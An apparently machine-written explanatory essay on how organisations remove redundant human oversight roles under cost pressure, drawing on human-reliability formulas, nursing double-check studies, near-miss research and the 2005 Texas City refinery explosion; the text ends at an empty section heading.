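# Cost pressure and the removal of redundant human oversight roles

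## What redundant human roles are and how they are removed

Organisations that run dangerous systems often employ a second person to catch the mistakes of the first, or of a machine. A chemical plant, for example, might have two operators in its control room every night. One runs the process, while the other watches the same screens, reads settings back before a valve opens and answers the phone when something breaks. If nothing breaks from January to September, a manager looking for savings sees a full salary with no visible output. In October the first operator, who is tired, enters the number of a tank that is already full. The second operator points this out, and they fix it in four seconds without recording the mistake.

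Airlines, railways, refineries and hospitals have argued for decades about whether to keep people in redundant oversight roles. Companies that run robotaxis, social media platforms and AI models now face the same choice.

A redundant role is a human job whose main safety value is to catch or recover from what another person or a machine misses. In everyday English, "redundant" means superfluous, and in Britain a redundant worker is one who is losing a job. Engineers use the word in nearly the opposite sense. Downer (2009) explains in *When Failure is an Option* that engineers call a part redundant if a backup can do its work when it fails, and that they associate the word with safety. The backup can be a person, and one NASA engineer described the astronaut in an Apollo capsule as a "redundant component".

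*Organisational change* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), defines a post as a position on the organisation chart and a role as a specific activity or responsibility. A company can therefore abolish a post and give its role to someone else, or lose the role even though the post remains.

### The forms of redundancy

A second operator watches or works the same system at the same time as the main operator. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *Aircraft Carrier Flight Operations at Sea*, describe an elaborate version. Before each landing, crews in separate compartments set the four engines that control the wires that stop the aircraft, matching the settings to its weight and speed. As many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening in. Experienced listeners barely follow the words but react when something departs from the routine. By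 April 1987 the USS Enterprise had completed 250,000 such landings, which required about a million settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting. The researchers credit the overlapping checks and the crew's familiarity with each other's jobs. But Navy records, like the log of the invented chemical plant, omit errors that somebody corrects in time, so nobody can count how many the listeners caught.

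A review layer is a step in which someone other than the author must check work before it takes effect. For example, a second radiologist reads a mammogram, or a programmer approves a colleague's code. Reviewers have more time than a second operator, though they may see only what the author gives them.

Some redundancy consists of sharing a workload, which leaves spare capacity that looks like idleness on a timesheet. Units on the carriers normally run below capacity so that if one fails, the others can absorb its tasks, a strategy Rochlin and colleagues call "stressing the survivor". Downer notes that Navy navigation teams keep individual workloads light enough for members to monitor and help each other.

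Other people stand by for emergencies. ONR defines a nuclear site's minimum staff complement as the number of qualified workers who must be present at all times, both for safe operation and for an adequate emergency response. The emergency requirement can call for more people than a quiet night needs. Standby staff may also have other work to do. Bunks are scarce at sea, so the Navy relies heavily on officers and senior sailors who know several jobs besides their own and can step in as a "shadow" unit. This kind of redundancy is cheap, but it is easy to lose by accident because it has no budget line of its own.

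An independent safety function consists of staff who assess risk and do not report to managers whose schedule or budget depends on the assessment. Their independence is worth little without the means to use it. Investigators of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia concluded that NASA's safety organisation lacked the resources and capability to be an effective voice on technical matters. *Nuclear Baselines and Management of Organisational Change* (2025), from Britain's nuclear Safety Directors Forum, cites this finding.

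One person can provide several of these at once. The second operator in the example watches, shares the load and stands by. Replacing that operator with an alarm covers the watching but not the other two jobs.

### Dependence, complacency, drift and near misses

Two people are safer than one only to the extent that they fail on different occasions. Dependence is the degree to which one checker's failure makes the other's more likely. Downer describes a Lockheed L-1011 that suffered a multiple engine failure after the same maintenance staff had worked on all three engines and left the same oil seals out of each. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft across wide oceans must have different people do the same job on each engine. People also influence one another in ways that spare parts do not. Bunn (2004) makes this point about guards at nuclear facilities in *Thinking about How Many Guards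 Will Do the Job*, a comment on work by the political scientist Scott Sagan. Sagan calls one such effect social shirking, in which each person assumes that the other will make up for anything they neglect.

Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor an automated system less carefully after seeing it work well for a long time. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) reviews 52 papers on how people work with automation. It reports that higher levels of automation reduce the workload people feel but make them more likely to miss a failure. People who rely on a working system may also forget how the underlying process works through lack of practice. Much of this research comes from settings such as cockpits and control rooms, and the reviewers ask how far it applies to office work.

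Drift is the gradual loss of safety margin in everyday practice, through steps that each seem reasonable. For example, the second operator starts answering the phone for the neighbouring unit, then starts taking breaks during tank transfers because transfers have always gone smoothly. Nobody decides to end the double check, but after a year it happens on perhaps half the shifts.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. In June 1982 a British Airways 747 lost all four engines in volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean, restarted them at lower altitude and landed safely in Jakarta. Until then, according to Downer, the industry had thought such a failure so improbable that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. The wrong tank number in October was also a near miss, but a plant can't learn from a near miss that nobody records.

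### Seven ways a role disappears

The plainest way is a layoff. The company dismisses the second operator, and everyone on the shift knows that the person has gone.

Merging two jobs is harder to notice, because every task is still assigned to someone. *Organisational change and major accident hazards*, guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, lists some of the management terms for such changes, including "delayering", "multi-skilling" and "downsizing". It also describes a 1992 fire at Hickson & Welch, a chemical company in Castleford, which killed five employees during the cleaning of a vessel that held unstable sludge. After a recent reorganisation, inexperienced team leaders who reported to an overworked area manager had organised the job. All the tasks and responsibilities had been reassigned, but to people who lacked the time or experience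 for them.

A company may instead keep the job but move the worker to a remote centre, where they depend on cameras, data links and telephones. The Energy Institute's *Managing major accident hazard risks (people, plant and environment) during organisational change* (2020) cites moving specialist staff away from a facility as an example of a large change, because it limits the chance to work together on site. In automated driving, the equivalent is remote assistance, in which staff outside the vehicle provide help ranging from advice to direct driving.

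Replacing a person with software can improve monitoring, since a program does not get tired, but the software takes over only the functions that somebody specified. HSE warns that most sites depend on unrecorded knowledge, relationships and activities, which are lost when staff leave unless managers make a specific effort to capture them. A sensor on the tank would have detected the October mistake, but not that the first operator was too tired to be working.

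A company can remove its independent safety function without cutting any jobs by dissolving its central safety group and moving the members to product or operations teams. They may well learn more about the work there, and the company keeps their expertise, but each now reports to a manager whose deadline they might need to question.

An organization can remove a role by leaving a vacancy unfilled, without anyone having to sign off on a decision. For example, an experienced reviewer retires, the organization postpones hiring until the next budget, and colleagues cover the work. By the time the budget arrives, the team has managed for a year without a replacement, and managers cite this as a reason not to hire one.

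The last way is to keep the post while the checking stops. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call this "fictional human oversight", where a reviewer remains in the procedure but cannot in practice exercise independent judgement, for example because they lack time, evidence or authority. Their perspective piece on AI systems does not estimate how common the problem is. Nuclear inspectors also check for this problem under ONR's *LC 36*, the guide to the licence condition on organisational capability. They must confirm that people can realistically do the work their posts require, because a filled post is not sufficient evidence that they can.

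### Why many cuts attract no announcement or review

Laws on layoff notices apply according to how many workers lose their jobs, regardless of what those workers were guarding against. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification* (1989) covers employers with at least 100 employees and requires 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. A mass layoff generally means that at least 500 full-time workers at a site lose their jobs within 30 days, or at least 50 if they make up a third of the full-time workers there. Separate cuts within 90 days can be added together to reach the threshold, unless the employer shows that they had distinct causes. Resignations, retirements and many transfers do not count. A company can therefore remove a dozen safety reviewers without notice if it makes no larger cut around the same time. The notice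 is meant to give workers time to find new jobs or retrain, so even a company that gives notice need not explain who will do the checking afterwards.

Safety rules can also miss the removal of a redundant operator. American plants that run certain hazardous chemical processes must assess the safety effects of changes to their process chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures or facilities, but staffing is not on the list. Fairfax (2009), in *Management of Organizational Change*, told regional officials of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) that a staffing or budget cut does need this review if it affects one of the five listed things, for instance if the remaining operators can no longer follow the existing procedures. But if an operator's watching and reading back appear in no written procedure, the plant could remove that operator without changing anything on the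 list, at least on paper.

After the 2005 explosions at BP's Texas City refinery, the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents, asked OSHA to write staffing changes, reorganisations and budget cuts into the rule itself. OSHA replied that the rule already covered such changes and promised guidance for its officials. CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2013) records that the board judged this an "unacceptable response" because a guidance memorandum is much less permanent than a rule and might not give employers fair warning. The board also cited a 2002 survey in which only 44 per cent of chemical processing companies assessed organisational change in their reviews. The survey predates the memorandum, so it cannot show whether the guidance helped.

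Engineers know how to test a new pump against its specification, but HSE says that the effects of reorganisation are less well understood than those of plant changes, and that companies lack robust, generally accepted methods for making reorganisation safe. The effects can also be subtle and slow to appear, so a manager who approves a staffing cut in March may still see good results in June.

Some regulators do demand a review. In California, Contra Costa Health's *Management of Organizational Changes* (2024) requires the industrial sites it covers to assess permanent staffing changes (those lasting more than 90 days) in operations, maintenance, health and safety or emergency response before they happen, and to consult employees. British nuclear operators face stricter rules. They must document why a proposed change that may affect safety is safe, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR)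 can order them to halt it. The burden of proof is on the operator, because every post and every change is assumed to be capable of affecting safety management unless the operator can show otherwise.

Gradual cuts are a problem even under this regime. ONR warns its inspectors about "salami slicing", in which a company divides a major change into small ones and assesses each separately. It also says that long-standing vacancies and long absences may call for an assessment, although replacing one post holder like for like normally does not.

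### When removing a role is right

Many redundant roles should be removed. Crews have shrunk for decades while many forms of transport became safer. Freight trains run with fewer people than they used to, and modern airliners have no flight engineer. Signals, engines and training improved over the same period, so the trend doesn't prove that each cut was harmless, but it does show that smaller crews don't always lead to more accidents.

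A second person is also seldom the best protection. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* (2026) argues that the most effective measures remove a hazard or make it much less likely by means other than redundancy, such as safer materials, simpler designs and interlocks (devices that block a dangerous action). Connectors that fit only one way reduce wiring errors, so a wiring inspector has fewer to find. Extra safeguards can also do harm. Downer describes how they complicate a system and can encourage people to take less care. Boeing argued that its 777 was safer with two engines than with four, because fewer engines meant fewer chances of a catastrophic engine failure.

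In the invented plant, engineers could fit an interlock that prevents a valve from opening into a full tank. The October mistake would then be harmless whether or not anyone was watching, and that part of the second operator's job could be removed. But the plant would still need somebody to answer the phone while the first operator dealt with a fire.

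## How much safety a second person adds

Suppose two people at the invented chemical plant check every tank number before a transfer, and each misses 10 per cent of the wrong ones. If their misses are unrelated, the second person also misses 10 per cent of the errors that got past the first, so the pair misses 1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1). Out of 1,000 wrong numbers, one checker misses 100, two miss 10 and three miss 1, so on this arithmetic each salary the plant adds cuts missed errors by a factor of ten.

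Real pairs rarely do this well. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) calls such independence between a worker and a checker "most unusual". Its method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), includes formulas for how far a pair falls short of independence. The handbook's final edition came out in 1983, and analysts still use the formulas.

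### The dependence formulas

THERP has five levels of dependence. Let p be the chance that each person, working alone, would miss an error. The formulas in the table give the chance that the second person misses an error the first has already missed. Multiplying that by p gives the chance that both miss it.

| Dependence | Chance that the second misses what the first missed | With p = 10% | Both miss, p = 10% | Both miss, p = 1% |
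|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 14.5% | 1.5% | 0.06% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 22.9% | 2.3% | 0.15% |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 55% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% | 1% |

Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the five formulas are versions of a single formula. Each has the form a + (1 − a)p, where a is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. One way to read a is as the share of cases in which the second person is bound to repeat the first person's miss. In the remaining cases, the second person checks as well as they would alone.

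Better training does little to strengthen a double check when the second person depends heavily on the first. Suppose training cuts each person's miss rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. An independent second person would then reduce the misses a hundredfold, but a highly dependent one would only halve them. However skilled the two become, a highly dependent checker still misses at least half of what the first person missed. Past a certain point, the plant gains more by having the two people look at the problem differently.

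The numbers are educated guesses. Swain and Guttmann first tried setting a to about 25, 50 and 75 per cent for the three middle levels, then dropped these values because even "low" dependence came out too far from independence. They chose the present values because these gave believable answers, called them interim, and doubted that anyone would fully solve the problem. More than four decades later, Yang and Park tried to estimate a from the errors of students starting up a simulated nuclear plant. For eight pairs of tasks they got values from about 20 to 100 per cent, well above THERP's low and moderate levels. But each estimate depends on one or two double failures in at most 16 runs, and the list includes only pairs with at least one double failure, which may push the values up. The same student also did both tasks in each pair, so the results provide little evidence about dependence between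 two people.

For routine checking, Swain and Guttmann tell analysts to assume high dependence between successive checkers and to give no credit for a third. They assume the same level of dependence between a person who does a task and a partner who reads out the steps and checks. If they are right, the plant's pair misses 5.5 per cent of wrong tank numbers, so adding the second person nearly halves the misses instead of cutting them to a tenth.

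### What makes two people miss the same thing

The simplest reason a second person misses an error is that both people rely on the same information. If two operators read a tank's level from one gauge and it sticks at empty, both will think the tank is empty. Swain and Guttmann compare this to a firm that fills in a customer's tax form. Although the firm can redo the arithmetic, it won't catch a believable but wrong expense figure. On a smaller scale, someone who copies a 3 so that it looks like an 8 may well read it as an 8 both times they add up the column.

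People can also share a mistaken understanding of a situation. Whaley and Kelly (2012) argue in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, written for users of a simplified method that borrows THERP's levels, that this is the main source of dependence between larger actions. An operator who has misdiagnosed the situation will probably keep making mistakes until new information changes their mind, whereas one who understands it but presses the wrong button is no more likely to get the next step wrong. A colleague who learned the same diagnosis on the same course may supply no new information. Even a different crew coming in hours later may not correct the mistake, because an organisation's culture can give everybody the same false belief.

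Two checkers who never speak to each other can still miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to spot than others. *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 system*, a paper on systems that work as long as either of two programs does, describes a model of this that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985. If one program fails on a case, the case was probably difficult, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too. The same reasoning applies to people. Suppose that 90 of every 100 wrong tank numbers are easy to notice, and each checker misses 5 per cent of them, while the other 10 are hard and each checker misses 55 per cent. Each checker misses 10 per cent overall, and multiplying those two rates suggests that both would miss the same error 1 per cent of the time. In fact both miss about 3.3 per cent of the errors, and nearly all of those are hard ones.

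The two people's expectations of each other can also weaken the check. A checker who trusts the operator expects the work to be right, and Swain and Guttmann write that such a checker will often miss an error in plain view. In their most pessimistic estimate, a supervisor who has told a worker to reopen a valve has a 90 per cent chance of still believing the job is done if the worker forgets. Deference can defeat a check even when the checker notices something. A junior operator who sees an odd tank number, for example, may assume that the senior operator has a reason for it. The person being checked may also take less care because somebody else will look at the entry afterwards. This would raise that person's own error rate, which is a fixed input in the formulas.

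A checker who expects mistakes, as in a novice's work, may take extra care. Swain and Guttmann put the checker's miss rate at 5 per cent rather than 10 for special checks of this kind.

### An experiment with two-person crews

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for oneself. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Automation bias and errors* (2000) that crews and individuals were equally likely to make errors that come from relying on the aid, although a second person might be expected to help notice when it is wrong. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment with the same comparison and results in much more detail.

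The study used 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In a simple computer flight simulation, they used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching four gauges and a map. An automated aid told them when a gauge or a point on the map required them to press a button. Six times it failed to announce an event, and six times it gave a wrong instruction. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. In the pairs, one student worked the controls, and the other helped watch the displays while doing up to 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

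On average, the crews, including crews of one, missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and obeyed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a second person made no statistically significant difference to either number, and neither did requiring students to verify the aid's instructions or showing the word "Verify" on the screen. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions they obeyed to 2.59, from 3.84 with the ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

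If one person misses 1.85 of six events, or 31 per cent, two such people working independently would both miss just under 10 per cent, or about 0.6 of six. With 48 crews in each group, a gap that large would very probably have shown up, though a small benefit might not have. The events weren't hard to see, since students in a related experiment who had no aid missed only 0.18 of six. So these pairs were much closer to complete dependence than to independence.

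That result does not apply directly to a control room. The students had only brief training, and the one meant to provide the second look had sums to do and could not press the buttons. Skitka also mentions a companion study in which professional pilots in two-person crews showed automation bias. That study had no pilots flying alone, so it can't show whether the second pilot helped.

### Double-checking medicines

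Many hospitals require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine before a patient receives it, but most have not measured the effect. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies of the practice, only three of which were of good quality. One of those three found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association and the third measured only whether nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 studies examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients. The reviewers concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show that two checks are better than one.

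One reason a second person can add little safety is that the second check is seldom independent. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2021), observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of these, but the nurses checked only 36 (1 per cent) independently. For more than 92 per cent, they made what the researchers call a primed check, in which one nurse gives the other information that may influence the answer, for instance by reading out the dose and asking if it is right. Among doses that required a double check, the error rate was not significantly lower for those that got one than for those that did not. Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

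The study included only 36 independent checks, far too few to show whether independent checking works, so it gives hospitals little reason to drop the second nurse. The quicker form of checking, which is the one nurses have time for, had little detectable effect. Errors were less common where double-checking was optional and nurses chose to do it, which hints that a second check can help. Those nurses may have paid more attention to a check they had asked for, but they may also have picked doses that differed in other ways.

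Double checks did better in a simulation. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors*, Douglass and colleagues (2018) planted two errors and had 43 pairs of nurses treat a simulated patient. Nurses noticed the wrong vial in 54 per cent of single checks and in every double check. They caught a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight in 9 per cent of single checks and 33 per cent of double checks. The sample was small and the margins of error very wide, so the exact gains are unreliable. Two nurses can still clearly catch more than one under some conditions, but two-thirds of the double checks missed the wrong dose, which takes a calculation to find.

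### Can adding a person make things worse?

In every row of the THERP table, the pair does at least as well as one person. Scott Sagan disputes this in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an essay on whether hiring more guards makes nuclear sites safer. He argues that extra guards can reduce security by introducing hidden common failures, encouraging the social shirking described earlier, and making managers confident enough to run bigger risks.

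The argument about common failures is strongest for guards, because a guard can be the threat. Two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her in 1984. If one guard in 1,000 would help a thief, a site with five guards has about a 0.5 per cent chance of employing such a person, and a site with 20 has about a 2 per cent chance. Each extra guard also adds less protection against outsiders than the one before, so at some point another guard makes the site less safe.

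Even a well-meaning checker can add errors by "correcting" work that was right. If an operator enters 1,000 tank numbers and gets 10 wrong, a checker who wrongly changes 1 per cent of the 990 correct ones creates about 10 new errors, as many as there were to catch. THERP's dependence formulas leave this out because they cover only errors that people miss. A plant can guard against it cheaply by having the two people settle any disagreement by checking the written order before the valve opens.

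Adding a second person could reduce safety if both people became less careful as a result. If one careful person misses 10 per cent of errors, two independent people do worse only if each misses more than about 32 per cent, over three times as many. At high dependence, the break-even point falls to about 17 per cent. Two people who share a screen and trust each other could plausibly slip that far, and a manager would find it hard to notice. The studies above do not show this happening, however. Skitka's pairs did neither better nor worse than individuals, and required double-checking in the children's hospital had no significant association with errors. These results fit better with a second person adding almost no benefit than with one doing harm.

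A second operator can make managers confident enough to take more risks. If the operator lowers the plant's miss rate from 10 to 5.5 per cent, an increase of about 80 per cent in the number of risky transfers cancels the gain. Doubling the number by running two transfers at once more than cancels it. Removing the second operator later does not by itself undo the increase, because the plant may well keep the faster schedule.

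Sagan is right that a second person can make a system less safe, and the calculations give some idea of when. But his argument is much stronger for guards with weapons and keys than for people who check tank numbers or doses, and neither Skitka's experiment nor the hospital studies include an example of a second person making things less safe. The mechanisms he describes are good reasons to find out what a particular second person does, but not a general argument for cutting the job.

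### Where a second person is worth most and least

A second person adds the most safety when they reach the answer independently. Swain and Guttmann estimate that a checker who takes their own measurement misses about 1 per cent of errors, compared with 10 per cent for ordinary checking with a written list and 20 per cent without one. In the studies of industrial inspection they drew on, inspectors caught 30 to 90 per cent of defects, and did worst when they watched passively and when defects were rare. In a well-run plant, this means that as the first operator makes fewer errors, the second gets worse at spotting them and the second operator's job looks increasingly like a waste of money.

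A check some hours later is often more independent, since the checker has had time to forget the first answer, but it may come too late. One of the handbook's examples is a backup diesel generator that a technician takes offline every Monday for a test. The technician forgets to reconnect it 1 per cent of the time, and an inspector who looks straight afterwards misses the error 10 per cent of the time, so the generator is out of action for 0.1 per cent of the time on average. Another check four days later lowers this to about 0.06 per cent. The later check is useful because the generator may sit idle all week, but it would not help with a tank that overflows in ten minutes, where only somebody present during the transfer can intervene.

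A second person adds the least safety where the process will make an error obvious while there is still time to act. Whaley and Kelly describe a shut-down nuclear plant where a valve stuck open and drained about 2,000 gallons of reactor coolant. Operators isolated the leak within 17 minutes. Had they misread the falling level, the pumps would eventually have begun to fail and set off alarms. Whaley and Kelly judge that these alarms would have made the operators reconsider, so they assume no dependence between missing the leak and failing to add water later. A good alarm can expose a mistake that a colleague would have gone along with, and it often costs less than a salary.

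A second operator prevents errors as well as catching them. Suppose that an operator alone in the control room, who also has to answer the phone, enters 20 wrong tank numbers in every 1,000 transfers. When a colleague takes the calls, the number falls to 10. The colleague is a highly dependent checker and catches 4.5 of those, leaving 5.5. If the colleague leaves, the number of uncorrected errors rises from 5.5 to 20. But an accountant who looks at the log of corrections, if the plant keeps one, will credit the colleague with only 4.5 errors per 1,000 transfers, because the log doesn't include the 10 that the colleague prevented by taking the calls.

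In an emergency, a lone operator may understand exactly what is wrong and still be unable to do everything that is needed. If the fire procedure needs one person at the control panel and another at a valve 200 metres away, one operator cannot carry it out, however alert they are. The chance of missing an error is therefore the wrong measure of how much safety a second person adds in an emergency.

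## How cost pressure and an accident-free record lead to cuts

Suppose the managers of the invented chemical plant must cut next year's costs by 10 per cent. Filling the second operator's seat around the clock takes about five people, allowing for holidays and sickness. At $120,000 each, they cost $600,000 a year. That expense appears in every budget, but the accidents they prevent don't, because they produce no bills.

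Managers considering whether to cut a second operator look up what that person does. Job descriptions seldom mention watching a colleague or being there in case of trouble, so the managers find mostly phone calls and paperwork, which somebody else can do. Uber gave a similar reason for cutting its test-car crews from two people to one, saying that staff could do the second person's note-taking from computer logs after the drive. The managers may also hire consultants, who find that similar plants manage with fewer people. The consultants compare wages and output, but not how close the other plants have come to an accident.

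When the safety manager objects to cutting the second operator, somebody points out that the plant has gone 20 years without a serious accident. The safety manager thinks this shows that the second operator is doing a good job, while the finance manager thinks the plant is safe enough to cut the role. Both explanations fit the record, but only the finance manager has a figure to offer, which is the money the cut would save.

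If the plant makes the cut, a quiet first year becomes an argument for the next one.

### Rasmussen's model

Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk for decades at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, thought this kind of pressure explained many disasters better than individual mistakes did. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes everyday work as moving within three boundaries: economic failure, a workload that people won't accept, and the point at which work stops being safe. Managers push work away from economic failure by demanding efficiency, and workers push it away from overload by finding easier ways to do the job. Both tend to move work towards the safety boundary. People also vary how they work from day to day, and these pressures favour the variations that save money or effort. Safety campaigns push the other way, but only while somebody keeps them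 going.

Redundancy makes the boundary harder to see. When a system has several layers of protection, removing one usually has no visible effect because the others still work. Whether one person's shortcut is safe therefore depends on the shortcuts other people have taken, perhaps in another department. At the invented plant, the maintenance manager might postpone testing a tank's high-level alarm because two operators watch the level, and the operations manager might remove one of those operators because the tank has an alarm. Each decision is reasonable if the other protection is sound, but the managers may not know about each other's decisions. Rasmussen expects protections in such systems to decay systematically when cost pressure dominates.

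Rasmussen's example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. The people responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers and timetable had each made decisions that suited their own work, and together these decisions left the ship in danger. A fairly ordinary slip could then start the accident, and preventing that slip would probably only have postponed it.

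The model explains how sensible people can cut too much without anybody deciding to take a large risk. But it has no units, so a manager can't use it to measure how far a plant is from the boundary. Rasmussen drew the pattern from reports on disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl. Organisations that came under the same pressure and stopped in time don't produce such reports, so the evidence can't show how often drift ends in an accident.

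### Why near misses can make people bolder

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argue that people often take a near miss as a success and feel safer afterwards, instead of seeing it as a warning that they are close to the limit of safe operation. In their first study, people read about a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure, and then rated the manager. Students and NASA staff gave similar ratings for the near miss and the success, and lower ones for the failure, even though the difference between a near miss and a failure is partly luck.

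The next experiments tested whether near misses change what people do. Students ran the daily operations of a simulated vehicle whose wheels could be damaged, and they were paid based on the results. In one version, according to the Dillon and Tinsley materials, everybody received data on past failures, but only one group read a paragraph about near misses. People with the near-miss information made riskier choices because the danger felt smaller to them.

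Some of this may be reasonable, since somebody who doesn't know how dangerous a task is should lower their estimate a little each time it goes well. But the students had estimates of the damage, and Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk that people calculate from the risk that they feel. The near misses changed the felt risk. A short simulation with small payments is also very different from a decision about staffing, which involves several people and takes months.

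Near misses don't always make people bolder. In *Close encounters*, Dillon describes a study of evacuation in South Carolina in 1996, when Hurricane Bertha missed the state and Hurricane Fran approached soon afterwards. The researchers looked for a "cry wolf" effect, in which people ignore the second warning because the first came to nothing, and did not find one. How people interpret a near miss seems to matter. In *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, Schneier (2015) quotes research by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, who found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur.

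The October mistake at the invented plant could go into the log as "tank number corrected before transfer" or as "second operator stopped a transfer into a full tank". Both are accurate. A manager who reads the first entry may think the system is working well, while a manager who reads the second is more likely to ask what would have happened with only one operator.

### What a clean record proves

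Suppose a company runs automated shuttle buses, each with an attendant who can stop it, and completes 100,000 trips without an accident. The 95 per cent upper bound on the accident rate is then roughly 3 per 100,000 trips, meaning that if the true rate were any higher, the company would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record. If the chance of an accident on each trip is r, the chance of n trips in a row without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. That chance falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3, so the upper bound is roughly 3/n.

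The rule assumes that every trip carries the same risk and that one trip doesn't affect another. It gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower.

However, the company can't use this bound to justify removing the attendants, because all 100,000 trips had an attendant on board. If attendants stopped 90 per cent of would-be accidents, the accident rate without them could be ten times higher. In general, if attendants stop a share s of would-be accidents, the upper bound without them is 3/n divided by (1 − s).

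| Share of would-be accidents that the attendant stops | Upper bound without the attendant, per 100,000 trips |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3 |
| 50% | 6 |
| 90% | 30 |
| 99% | 300 |

The better the attendants are, the less the company can learn from a clean record about what would happen without them. The company doesn't know which row applies to it, and it can't find out by counting more accident-free trips with attendants on board. Ten times as many trips would divide every figure in the right-hand column by ten, but the bottom figure would still be a hundred times the top one.

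Records of what the attendants did would help more. If they never had to step in during the 100,000 trips, and the company can trust that they would have reported it, then no accidents happened or were prevented. The bound of 3 per 100,000 then applies to the buses on their own, and the company has a reasonable case for a cut. If the attendants stepped in 40 times, someone has to work out how many of those events would otherwise have ended in a crash. A trial in which some buses run without attendants avoids the flaw, but it exposes passengers to the risk the company is trying to measure.

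### A break-even sum

The invented plant saves $600,000 a year by removing the second operator. Suppose a serious tank fire would cost $60 million, including a sum for deaths and injuries. Because 1 per cent of $60 million is $600,000, the cut breaks even if it adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of such a fire, or one extra fire every hundred years on average.

Suppose also that with two operators the chance of a fire is 0.2 per cent a year, or one fire in 500 years. If removing one operator doubles that chance to 0.4 per cent, the expected extra loss is $120,000 a year, and the plant gains $480,000 a year overall. If the chance instead rises tenfold, to 2 per cent, the expected extra loss is $1.08 million a year, and the plant loses $480,000 a year overall. The plant breaks even if the chance rises sixfold.

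So the decision depends almost entirely on how much the risk would rise, which the plant's record can't show. Twenty years without a fire, all with two operators, rules out only yearly fire rates above about 14 per cent. That is too little data to distinguish a rate of 0.2 per cent from one of 2 per cent, let alone predict the rate with one operator.

The plant's record after the cut won't soon show whether the cut was safe, either. Even if the risk has risen tenfold, the plant has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding a fire for the next five years and a 67 per cent chance of avoiding one for the next 20. A manager who makes this bad decision and leaves after five years will therefore probably have a clean record and a reputation for controlling costs.

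### Texas City

The best-documented case of budget targets affecting control-room staffing is BP's refinery at Texas City, where an explosion on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. The CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) traces the staffing decisions back more than a decade. In 1994 Amoco, which then owned the refinery, compared staffing there and at its refinery in Indiana with industry benchmarks. Amoco concluded that cutting staff by 18 per cent would save $22 million to $33 million, and that a 31 per cent cut, to match the leanest refineries, would save $42 million to $61 million. The larger cut would leave crews with nobody spare for absences or emergency shutdowns. Two years later, an assessment recorded workers' fears that they couldn't handle serious upsets with minimum staffing.

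After BP merged with Amoco, its chief executive set business units a target of cutting cash costs by at least 25 per cent from 1998 levels by 2001. The head of one BP refinery thought this unsafe after years of earlier cuts and refused to carry it out in full. The Texas City refinery came close to the target, reducing its fixed costs by about 23 per cent in one year. It cut staff across the plant and in 1999 merged two control-room jobs, so that one operator ran two process units.

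The refinery's review of that merger recommended a second control-room operator for critical stages of startup and shutdown, which need much more manual control and judgement. In 2001 the refinery gave the same operator a third unit, and another review recommended two operators for any planned startup. Managers didn't apply this recommendation to the section of the plant that later exploded. BP estimated that running the three units in normal conditions took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift.

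BP ordered another 25 per cent cut for 2005, this time to capital spending, and the refinery's manager won back less than half of it. The 1999 cut had already removed the second control-room operator.

On the morning of the explosion, one operator was running all three units and restarting a 170-foot distillation tower after maintenance. The operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row, sleeping five or six hours a night. The supervisor who knew the unit left for a family emergency, and nobody with experience of it took over. For more than three hours, the crew pumped flammable liquid into the tower without letting any out. The level gauge measured only the bottom nine feet. At 1.04 p.m. it showed about eight feet when the true level was 158 feet, and the separate high-level alarm never sounded. At about 1.20 p.m. liquid that had overflowed from the tower shot out of a vent stack,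 formed a vapour cloud and ignited. Everyone who died was in or near temporary trailers, some of which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum at the base of the stack.

### What the investigators attributed to staffing

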